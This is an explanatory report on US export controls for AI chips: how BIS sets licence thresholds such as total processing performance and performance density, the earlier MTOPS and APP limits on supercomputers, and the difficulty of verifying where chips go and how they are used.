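# US export controls on AI chips: performance thresholds and the verification problem

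## What a chip export control measures and why it need not judge a model

United States export controls on AI chips require a government licence to send certain high-performance processors to certain countries or customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Their main target is China, because the US government wants to keep the Chinese armed forces from using the most advanced AI. Since October 2022, BIS has used how fast a chip calculates to determine whether it needs a licence. Later versions of the rules also consider how much of that speed is packed into a given area of silicon and how quickly the chip reads its memory. Because these are all properties of the chip, nobody has to examine an AI model to apply the limits.

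Setting controls by chip performance spares officials the hard problem of deciding how dangerous a given model is. But a licensing rule also depends on where a chip ends up, who controls the company that bought it and what that company does with it, and officials in Washington cannot observe any of this directly. The central question about the policy is whether these facts are as hard to establish as a model's risk.

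### When an export needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to list sensitive goods and forbid their export without permission. Its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). One part of it, *Steps for Using the EAR*, sets out the order in which exporters should apply the rest and explains which items the rules cover. American goods remain subject to the EAR after they leave the country. So do some goods made abroad with American technology, under the foreign direct product rule. Most publicly available software and technology is not subject to the EAR.

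The core of the EAR is the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090 (the 3 stands for electronics, the A for physical goods), and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. An entry describes the item, often with numerical limits, and gives the reasons for controlling it. Gravity meters, under 6A007, have three: national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. For most entries, the exporter then consults the Country Chart, a grid of destinations and reasons for control, where an X means the export needs a licence.

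For AI chips, the entry itself names the destinations. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) chose the countries on lists D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile proliferation) and D:5 (US arms embargoes, including China), excluding any country also on two lists of American partners. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how a November 2026 rule restored that scope and added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS saw a risk that buyers there would pass chips on to China.

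Exporters classify their own goods. They can ask BIS for a ruling, but if they misclassify a good that needs a licence, they still need the licence. Goods that match no entry go into a residual class, EAR99, and even these can need a licence, since some prohibitions apply to everything subject to the EAR. For example, an exporter may not supply a prohibited end user or end use, or go ahead with a sale knowing that a violation is about to occur. A licence exception removes the licence requirement if stated conditions are met. BIS created one in October 2023 for consumer chips and weaker data-centre chips. A seller shipping to China had to notify BIS first and wait out a 25-day review.

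A chip that needs a licence can still be exported if BIS grants one. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications, and this licence review policy can matter as much as the technical limit. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason against it. Under a presumption of denial, they are likely to refuse it. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. In October 2023 BIS set a presumption of denial for controlled chips going to China. It set a presumption of approval for the same chips going to listed countries other than Macau and those in D:5, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

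In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, and of comparable and weaker chips, from presumed denial to case-by-case review, subject to a long list of conditions. The chips still needed a licence, but BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when they see some chance of success.

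### What an AI chip does

A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators, consists largely of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the input by these weights and adds the results, layer after layer. An AI accelerator is a chip that performs a huge number of these multiplications and additions at once. Many accelerators developed from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens.

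People in the field call this calculating work "compute." The word can mean the total number of operations a particular job uses, or the rate at which a piece of hardware can perform them, measured in operations per second, which is what chip controls limit.

The rate at which a chip performs operations depends on bit length, the number of binary digits it uses for each number. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and eight bits only 256, so shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can usually process more of them per second. Counting operations alone would therefore overstate the performance of a chip that works on short numbers. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which accounts for both speed and bit length.

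In training, a developer sets a model's weights by running large amounts of text or images through the network and repeatedly adjusting it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reported that the compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months, growing about 350 million times in 13 years. The computing power that a dollar buys took two years or more to double, so developers made up the difference by spending more and buying more chips.

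A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set 10^26 operations as the level at which developers had to notify the government of a training run. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to complete a run of that size. Twenty thousand such chips would need 58 days, and longer in practice, because no cluster keeps every chip fully busy. Amazon's cloud business had announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips by early 2024, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that it draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling.

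Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with other chips. Chips that share a job constantly exchange intermediate results, and they sit idle when the exchange is slow. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads and writes its working memory, and it matters most during inference, when a model is in use. A chatbot writes its reply in small pieces, and for each piece the chip must read the model's weights from memory. If the weights fill 100 gigabytes and the chip reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, it can read them all at most 40 times a second, however fast its arithmetic. Operators reduce the effect of this limit by answering many users with each pass through the weights.

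When Sastry and colleagues wrote, running one copy of a large model took perhaps a few dozen chips, far fewer than training it. Serving millions of people takes thousands. They cite estimates from Amazon and Nvidia that inference makes up 80 to 90 per cent of the companies' AI computing. A limit on chips therefore affects both how widely a country can use AI and what it can train.

### The case for regulating hardware

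Sastry and colleagues, from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI, explain most fully why a government might regulate AI through its hardware. AI development needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and can't be recalled once published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A trained model is just as portable, since a thief can steal its weights or a developer can post them online. Skill is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state can do to control it.

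A chip, by contrast, is a physical object. Two companies cannot use it at the same time, and whoever holds it can shut others out. Large numbers of chips need industrial-scale buildings, cooling and power, so they are hard, though not impossible, to hide. Few firms can make them. In early 2024 Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, built the lithography machines that TSMC relied on. These shares will have changed since, but a regulator still has far fewer chip makers than chip users to deal with.

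Performance is also measurable, provided the rule defines how to calculate it. The October 2022 rule counted trillions of operations per second, and companies complained that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation". The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted the point and introduced TPP a year later, with what it called "objective criteria" for the calculation. With such a definition, two engineers working from the same data sheet should get the same number, and a laboratory can check it. Under the January 2026 rule, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment of H200-class chips before it leaves for China.

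Judging models would be much harder than measuring chips. When a company sells a chip, the model that someone may later train on it does not yet exist, and the same chip may help train many models. A model can be tested for dangerous abilities only after at least some of its training, and a foreign developer has no obligation to submit to an American test. Researchers also disagree about what test results mean. Sastry and colleagues describe a dispute over abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Critics attribute the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer to a math problem. Others reply that all-or-nothing success is often what matters in the real world. Sastry and colleagues still expect better capability tests to allow better-targeted policy eventually.

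In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a control on models themselves, ECCN 4E091, which covered the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. It was part of the wider AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, removing 4E091 as well.

This is not an endorsement of export controls by Sastry and colleagues, who warn that denying chips to a country can sharpen political tensions and strengthen its incentive to make its own chips. Many of their proposals, such as an international chip registry and reporting by cloud companies, would let regulators keep track of chips after they are sold, which a performance threshold does not do.

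### From chip performance to risk

BIS's own reasons are narrower and concern national security. In the October 2023 rule, the agency argued that advanced chips train "frontier" models, the most capable of their day, and that these models can improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons and speed up military planning and logistics. The possible uses it named ranged from automatic target recognition to guidance for hypersonic missiles, and elsewhere in the rule it pointed to China's surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities. BIS also argued for controlling the chips themselves because China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian technology to military needs, makes it much harder for officials and exporters to tell which sales are purely civil.

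The argument depends on using chip performance as a proxy for computing power, computing power as a proxy for model capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Of these, BIS can measure only chip performance.

Total computing power depends on the number of chips as well as the performance of each. ECCN 3A090 tests a single chip, so a buyer could in principle assemble many weaker ones, and BIS added a second measure in 2023 partly to stop that. Scaling laws give good statistical support for the link between computing power and capability. As developers add compute, data and model size, a model's error in predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve. The curve is a much less reliable guide to whether a model can do a particular task. Better algorithms also get more from the same hardware, so any fixed limit on compute becomes less restrictive over time. Sastry and colleagues call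 training compute "only a high-level proxy" for capability.

The amount of compute a system uses can understate or overstate its risk. A small, specialised military system may be dangerous and need little compute. During the comment period on the 2022 rule, one respondent argued that China's weapons run mainly on older, domestically made chips that American controls barely affect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conceded that some do, but held that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design need advanced chips. Large amounts of compute can also serve harmless purposes. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays, from its new restriction on data centres, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat. Applying that exemption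 requires knowing what the chips are being used for.

### The four questions of fact

The EAR direct every exporter to establish what an item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it, as well as the recipient's other conduct, such as financing a weapons project. For AI chips, the first four are the chip's specifications, location, customer and use. A performance threshold covers only the specifications.

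If a company in Malaysia orders H200s, the data sheet gives the chips' specification, and a laboratory can confirm it. Since November 2026, the destination alone has been enough to require a licence, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files certain reports. But the exporter knows only where it is sending the chips, and a reseller could send them elsewhere the following month.

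The customer's identity may be as hard to determine as the chips' final location. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm therefore counts as Chinese for this purpose, and the exporter has to trace the subsidiary's ownership to learn that it needs a licence.

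How the chips are used is the hardest thing to observe. The Malaysian company might keep every chip in its own building and rent the computing power over the internet to customers in China. The November 2026 rule requires a licence when the exporter knows that a data centre will supply such customers with compute above a set total. Satellite pictures can reveal a large data centre, but Sastry and colleagues point out that they do not show which models it hosts or whether it does AI work at all. A regulator depends on the operator's records for that information.

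A chip's specification stays the same after the sale, while its location, owner and use can change. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule applies if the company holding the chips later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, even if that company took no part in the original export.

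## Performance limits on computers before AI chips, 1979 to 2021

The United States and its allies limited exports of fast computers decades before BIS set any limit for AI chips. They worried mainly that the computers would be used for nuclear weapons design, codebreaking and military command systems. From the early 1990s, US exporters calculated a speed score for each machine and needed a licence if the score was above a set limit. Officials had to keep raising the limit, and they still had to find out where the machines went and who used them.

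### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in January 1950 and had 15 members by 1953. It was not based on a treaty and could not enforce its decisions. Members agreed on lists of goods they would not sell to communist countries, and met every week in Paris to consider exceptions, which needed every member's consent. The Office of Technology Assessment, in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), counted 836 approvals and 31 refusals in 1977. The United States had objected to 30 of the refused requests. Computers made up more than 60 per cent of the approved exceptions by value, probably because American companies led the market and often asked to sell them.

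As the Cold War ended, CoCom halved its list of controlled civilian technologies. Tech Monitor reported that Western companies could now sell minicomputers, personal computers and workstations to the Soviet Union. CoCom closed in 1994. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2003), describes its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996. Wassenaar members tell each other about sales of arms and sensitive goods, but no member can block another's exports.

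### MTOPS and the race with ordinary computers

In 1991 the US Commerce Department began to rate computers by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The exporter calculated a machine's maximum speed from its design, without timing it on a real program. The formula counted operations on both short and long numbers and combined all the machine's processors into a single score.

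MTOPS ratings did not account for the time a computer spends fetching data from memory or passing it between processors, so machines with equal ratings could perform quite differently. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), describes a 1997 meeting at which government, industry and university experts found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

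In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan were in tier 1, and countries such as Iran and Libya, which could buy almost nothing, were in tier 4. Tier 3 held about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and had separate limits for military and civilian buyers. The table gives the levels above which exports to these countries needed a licence, according to GAO and to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

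| Date announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |

The limit rose more than 400-fold in nine years. By 2001 a typical new desktop computer scored between 2,000 and 6,000 MTOPS, at least ten times the government's 1992 threshold for a high-performance computer.

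GAO doubted that the 1996 increase had been necessary so early. The administration had relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that such computers were too widely available to control. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the study because it lacked evidence for that conclusion and did not assess how countries of concern could use the machines. In a companion report, also titled *Export Controls*, GAO found that tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in those countries. Ordinary processors soon became fast enough to make the 1996 limits obsolete.

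In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected a 6,100 MTOPS processor that autumn and a widely available 26,000 MTOPS computer by early 2001. The administration set the new limit just above that, at 28,000 MTOPS, arguing that it could not control goods that companies sold in such numbers. It tripled the limit five months later.

GAO objected that the administration had not examined the military consequences. A 1997 law required the president to consider every significant military use of computers at the new level. The August 2000 report mentioned 22 uses, but a study for the Defense and Commerce departments had found 172 on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 were on machines between the previous civilian limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one.

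Even the longer list could not show what a limit would prevent. The study warned that a program might run on a slower machine than the one recorded, or fail on a faster one. US security agencies had also given few answers when asked for the study which countries could make productive use of such computers. Officials could not choose a sensible MTOPS limit without judging military risk, although exporters could apply one without doing so.

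AI chip limits face the same pressure from faster consumer products. BIS created a licence exception for consumer chips in October 2023 partly in response.

### Visits to exported computers

The 1996 rules left exporters to decide whether a tier 3 buyer was civilian or military. In 1997, several high-performance computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without a licence. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Russia reportedly installed 16 IBM computers at the site where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. A Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold another computer to a Chinese army weapons institute in Changsha. That computer went back to the United States in November 1997.

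Reports of such evasions prompted Congress to add export rules for computers to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 1998. President Clinton signed it on 18 November 1997 despite two earlier veto threats (Arms Control Association, *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened*, 1997). The Bureau of Export Administration (1998), as BIS was then called, put its computer export rules into effect the following February. Exporters had to give notice before shipping a computer rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and the sale needed a licence if any reviewing agency objected within ten days. The law also required Commerce to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a tier 3 country, whether or not the sale had needed a licence.

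GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reviewed the first results. By March 1999 exporters had given notice of 938 sales, and agencies had objected to 101. Commerce approved 16 of the resulting licence applications, denied 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales. Some exporters withdrew their applications and sold their customers computers below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no licence.

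In the law's first year, companies exported 390 computers covered by it, and Commerce completed visits to check 104 of them, or 27 per cent. It checked 21 of 33 in Russia, 20 of 29 in India, 42 of 82 in Israel and one of 191 in China.

China refused all such visits until June 1998, calling them a violation of its sovereignty. That month it agreed to allow them under certain conditions, but not for the 105 computers that had already arrived. The agreement also did not cover another 82 computers because their exporters had not obtained a certificate from the Chinese government naming the end user. US rules did not require the certificate for all computers above 2,000 MTOPS until February 1999. Commerce considered it futile to ask to see the older machines, although the law required it to check them.

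Inspectors had instructions to record a computer's serial number and location, and to ask who could use it remotely and for what. They also looked for signs of military ownership and for security that seemed too strict for a commercial site. Commerce rated all 104 completed checks as favourable, meaning that an inspector saw the machine and noticed nothing inconsistent with the terms of sale. In a further case, still under investigation, a check found two computers that a distributor had apparently resold to a military user.

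GAO concluded that visits could confirm a computer's location but were limited as evidence of how it was used. An inspector could find the computer in place and still not know what it had calculated before the visit.

Commerce complained that the visits took agents away from investigations and would become impossible as computers grew faster and cheaper. GAO replied that the department had offered no analysis to support this. The backlog did grow, and in January 2002 a Commerce official put it at about 700 inspections, some of them for computers that were no longer advanced enough to control. The official also testified that China had denied access to advanced machines with potential military uses. BIS still carries out checks after shipment, now including checks on AI chips.

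### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

Limiting the performance of each computer does little if a buyer can link many weaker ones. By 1999, researchers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The linking equipment added only 10 to 30 per cent to the cost of the computers. In December 2000, GAO compared this performance with the new limit of 28,000 MTOPS and judged the control system "ineffective". Its report included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

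The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, found that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. They were also harder to run than to build, because staff had to do much of the scheduling that a supercomputer vendor's software would automate. The laboratory's analysts thought this was less of an obstacle in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap. Some problems could not be divided among separate computers, and a limit on single machines might still work for those.

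A later GAO review supports the more moderate view that clustering weakened the limit but did not make it worthless. In December 2001, the Bush administration sent Congress a report to justify raising the limit again. GAO pointed out that the increase would let countries of concern buy computers that they had found difficult to build themselves. GAO added that the United States could not monitor how buyers used many of the computers it exported.

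GAO's 2000 report also listed 12 ideas for improving or replacing the system, but did not test whether they would work. One was to control the equipment that links computers, but companies around the world already made it. The Defense Department was considering a measure based on how quickly processors could exchange data with main memory. A third idea was to attach a device to the computer that would report back to the United States. Government experts objected that the device would need the buyer's cooperation, that the buyer could tamper with it, and that even remote monitoring could not show what the computer was being used for. People have made similar proposals in the debate over AI chips.

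### Adjusted peak performance

In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP), which it had proposed to the other Wassenaar members together with Japan. APP is measured in weighted teraflops (WT), where a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second. It counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, the long numbers that scientific simulations need. The formula is:

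APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is each processor's peak rate in teraflops, and W is a weight, set at 0.9 for vector processors (specialised chips that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers) and 0.3 for all others. The weights roughly reflect the share of peak speed each kind achieves on real scientific work.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), calculates the score of an ordinary AMD processor. The processor runs at 2.6 billion cycles a second and completes two operations per cycle, so its peak rate, R, is 0.0052 teraflops. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 weighted teraflops (WT). A server with four such processors scores 0.00624 WT, less than a hundredth of the 0.75 WT limit that BIS set in 2006.

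A cluster of 256 of these servers connected with Ethernet, the common office network, contained 1,024 processors but still scored 0.00624 WT and needed no licence, because the rules did not add together machines joined by standard networks. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 processors of the same speed did need a licence. Cray linked the processors with specially designed hardware, so the exporter had to count them all, which gave a score of about 1.6 WT.

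BIS left out clusters deliberately. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the agency noted that Chinese clusters of ordinary computers already ranked among the world's 500 fastest systems. It focused on specialised machines, which it thought mattered most to national security and which it could still control. The AI chip rules, by contrast, take aggregation into account. In its rule on remote access, for example, BIS considers the total computing power that a data centre supplies to certain customers.

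The 2006 rule kept the reporting that supported checks after shipment. The new limit later needed raising too, and in February 2011 the president sent Congress a report on a further increase, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

APP was badly suited to AI chips, which do much of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. BIS had stopped counting operations on short numbers because cheap processors performed many of them for sound and video, and counting them made those processors look up to twice as capable at scientific work as they were. Under APP, a chip that cannot calculate with 64-bit numbers scores zero, however fast it trains a neural network. With total processing performance, its measure for AI chips, BIS counts the shorter operations again.

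## The chip thresholds of October 2022 and October 2023

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its first performance limits for AI chips. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created entry 3A090 for chips and entry 4A090 for computers. Exporters needed a licence to send either to China, and BIS reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial. Nvidia soon began selling Chinese customers chips that fell just outside the definition in 3A090, and BIS rewrote that definition in October 2023.

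An exporter can apply either version of 3A090 with little more than the chip's data sheet. The 2022 rule also included a supercomputer control, which depends on what the exporter knows about the buyer's plans.

### The two limits of October 2022

Under the original definition, a chip needed a licence only if it met both of two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at a rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions and all its connections. BIS did not count data passing between the chip and its working memory.

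A chip could reach a score of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip could work at several bit lengths, the exporter had to use whichever gave the highest score.

Nvidia's A100, which the company released in 2020, was one of the main chips for training AI models at the time. Nvidia rates it at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

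312 × 16 = 4,992

On 8-bit numbers the rated speed doubles to 624 trillion operations a second, so the score is still 4,992. On 64-bit numbers, the kind that counts under adjusted peak performance, the A100 performs 19.5 trillion operations a second and scores only 1,248. The exporter had to use the higher score, which is 4 per cent above the limit. NVLink, Nvidia's system for connecting chips directly, gives the A100 an interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the other limit. The A100 therefore needed a licence.

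Besides GPUs, BIS wrote the definition to cover chips that a customer can reconfigure with software, chips built for a single task, and chips with artificial neurons built into their circuits. Some experimental chips are analog, so they represent numbers by signal strength and have no bit length. For these, the exporter multiplied the number of operations by 8. If a chip combined several kinds of computing unit, the exporter added their scores.

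The interconnect limit applied to chips that reached the specified bandwidth or could be programmed to reach it, so a manufacturer could not avoid the control with a software setting that the buyer might later reverse.

### The A800 and the H800

In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same computing speed as the A100, and so the same score of 4,992, but Nvidia had cut its interconnect bandwidth from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. 3A090 covered only chips that reached both the computing and bandwidth limits, so the A800 did not need a licence under it. Nvidia said buyers could not program the chip to exceed the bandwidth limit.

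Nvidia then did the same with its newer and much faster H100. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 15,832, more than three times the limit. The version for China, the H800, kept the H100's speed on the short numbers used in AI but cut the interconnect bandwidth from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained models on H800s.

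The definition required both properties, so it did not limit the arithmetic speed of a chip with slower connections. Its effect therefore depended on how much the slower connections would hamper training. Engineers can recover some of the lost time by dividing the work so that the chips exchange less data, or by having the chips calculate while they wait for data.

By October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that some chips outside the definition offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It based this on press and other public reports, comments on the 2022 rule and information from the intelligence agencies. The new definition dropped interconnect bandwidth, so slowing a chip's connections no longer helped it avoid the control. The A800 and H800 needed a licence from then on.

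When a company asked how to calculate the transfer rate, BIS said in its published replies to comments that it was keeping this parameter in the revised 3A090. But the new text of 3A090 omits it. In *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions* (National Law Review, 2023), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs listed the removal first among the changes. A limit of 150 gigabytes a second remains in 3A991.p, an entry for less powerful chips. BIS controls these chips mainly for anti-terrorism reasons, which in 2022 meant that exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea needed a licence.

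BIS was still considering limits on connections between chips. In the same rule, it asked companies whether they could build products useful for small AI jobs but not for training the largest models. Its example was a set of up to 256 AI chips that could communicate quickly with each other but could not send or receive more than one gigabyte a second outside the set. Each device would prove its membership with a cryptographic signature, using a secret key held in tamperproof hardware. BIS suggested it could exempt such products from 3A090 and 4A090, and asked what they would cost, how soon companies could sell them and whether anyone would buy them.

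This would be a much stricter limit than the one Nvidia had met with the A800. A buyer could link any number of A800s, though with slower connections, whereas the proposed hardware would limit how many chips could be linked. It would also have to keep working even if the buyer tried to defeat it, so BIS asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent.

### How total processing performance works

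The 2023 rule replaced the product of TOPS and bit length with total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the chip's processing units

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately on their data sheets, so the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 to match.

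The A100 performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992, the same as its score under the old rule. BIS also kept the limit of 4,800, so the formula mainly clarified what to count.

One doubt was which bit length to use when calculating a chip's score. Under the 2022 rule, exporters used the bit length of the longest number going into or coming out of an operation. AI chips often multiply 8-bit numbers but keep the running total as a 32-bit number, because the total soon becomes too large for 8 bits. Read literally, the 2022 wording could give such a chip four times the score that its 8-bit multiplications would suggest. The 2023 rule counts only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

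The 2022 rule included bit manipulation among the operations it counted, and one commenter pointed out that this could mean almost any kind of data processing. BIS tied the measure more closely to training and running neural networks by restricting the count to multiply-accumulate operations.

Exporters must also ignore a shortcut called sparsity. Many of a neural network's weights can be set to zero without much harm to its answers. Nvidia's recent chips can skip multiplications by zero if two of every four weights are zero, which doubles their rated speed. For the A100, this would give 624 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and a TPP of 9,984. BIS instead uses the speed for dense operations, in which the chip performs every multiplication. Nvidia's advertised speed for its RTX 4090 gaming card, about 1,321 trillion AI operations a second, assumes sparsity, and the dense figure is about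 661 trillion.

TPP is a theoretical maximum. BIS takes a chip's speed to be the highest its manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. Like MTOPS, TPP leaves out the time a chip spends waiting for data. When BIS dropped the interconnect limit, it made the definition harder to avoid but also removed the only part that dealt with moving data.

### Why BIS added performance density

To stop buyers from replacing one controlled chip with several smaller ones, the Bureau of Industry and Security added performance density, which measures how much computing power a chip has for its size:

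Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die area of 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. Splitting that design into two equal chips would halve the TPP and area of each, so the density would stay the same.

The same reasoning applies to chiplets, small dies that a manufacturer joins in one package to work as a single chip. The exporter adds up their performance and area, but only logic dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area, so memory is excluded. Non-planar transistors stand up from the surface of the silicon, and manufacturers generally use them in their more advanced processes. Without the transistor condition, a designer could have cheaply lowered a chip's performance density by adding a large die made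 with an older process.

BIS combined the two measures in four tests. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any of them:

- **3A090.a.1:** TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever the density.
- **3A090.a.2:** TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more.
- **3A090.b.1:** TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92.
- **3A090.b.2:** TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

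Paragraph a covers the chips that worried BIS most, and paragraph b covers weaker ones that an organisation with enough money could still use to train large AI systems. The A100 meets both tests in paragraph a, exceeding the TPP limit by 4 per cent and the density limit by 2 per cent.

The tests cover many smaller chips but not the smallest. If a company split the A100's design into three chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and a density of 6.04, and would still need a licence. If it split the design into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248, and 3A090 would not apply at any density. A buyer could still build a large system from chips this small, but would need more chips, boards and cables to reach the same total performance.

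A manufacturer can also get under the limits by making a chip larger without making it faster. A chip with a TPP just below 2,400 must have a density below 3.2, so its die must be larger than 750 square millimetres. This is possible because the machines that print advanced chips can expose about 850 square millimetres at a time. Between 2,400 and 4,800, the density must be below 1.6. A chip near the top of that range would need about 3,000 square millimetres of advanced logic, or roughly four dies of the largest printable size. The highest practical TPP for a single-die chip is therefore just under 2,400.

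### Data-centre chips and gaming chips

Ordinary computers overtook the MTOPS limits in the 1990s, and BIS foresaw a similar problem with graphics cards. Gamers also want fast chips, so a density limit would catch more of their cards each year. In a note to 3A090, BIS therefore excluded chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres and have a TPP below 4,800, regardless of their density.

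The exclusion depends on whether a company designed or marketed a chip for data centres, which is a judgement about intended use in a definition that otherwise consists of numbers. A laboratory cannot measure this, and a buyer can still put gaming cards into a server. BIS seems to have recognised the weakness, since it asked the public how to define data-centre chips more precisely. The exclusion is a compromise between controlling every fast chip and leaving the gaming market alone.

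Gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more still fall under 3A090.a. BIS made them and the data-centre chips in paragraph b eligible for Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), a licence exception it created in October 2023. Data-centre chips in paragraph a could not use it.

| | TPP of 4,800 or more | Below 4,800 but within 3A090.a | Within 3A090.b |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For data centres** | Licence | Licence | Notice to BIS |
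| **Not for data centres** | Notice to BIS | No requirement | No requirement |

The seller needed a written purchase order to send a chip to China under the exception, unless the chip was a sample. One notice to BIS covered all shipments under the same order. At the end of the 25-day review, the seller received either a confirmation number to enter in the customs filing or a message that it could not use the exception. BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year.

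The seller could not use the exception for a military buyer or a military purpose. The procedure gave BIS a chance to examine the first customer, but BIS required no new notice when someone in China passed the chips on to another company there. The resale was lawful only if the new buyer was also eligible, and BIS had to rely on other information to learn who that buyer was.

### The two rules applied to seven chips

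The table below shows what an exporter would have needed under 3A090 to send each of seven Nvidia chips to China. The scores are rounded and based on speeds and die sizes that Nvidia published or industry sources reported. The RTX 4090D and H20 appeared after BIS announced the 2023 rule, so their results under the 2022 rule are hypothetical.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
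|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | None | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| L4 | 1,940 | 64 | 6.6 | None | Licence |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 64 | 8.7 | None | Notice to BIS |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 64 | 7.7 | None | None |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | None | None |

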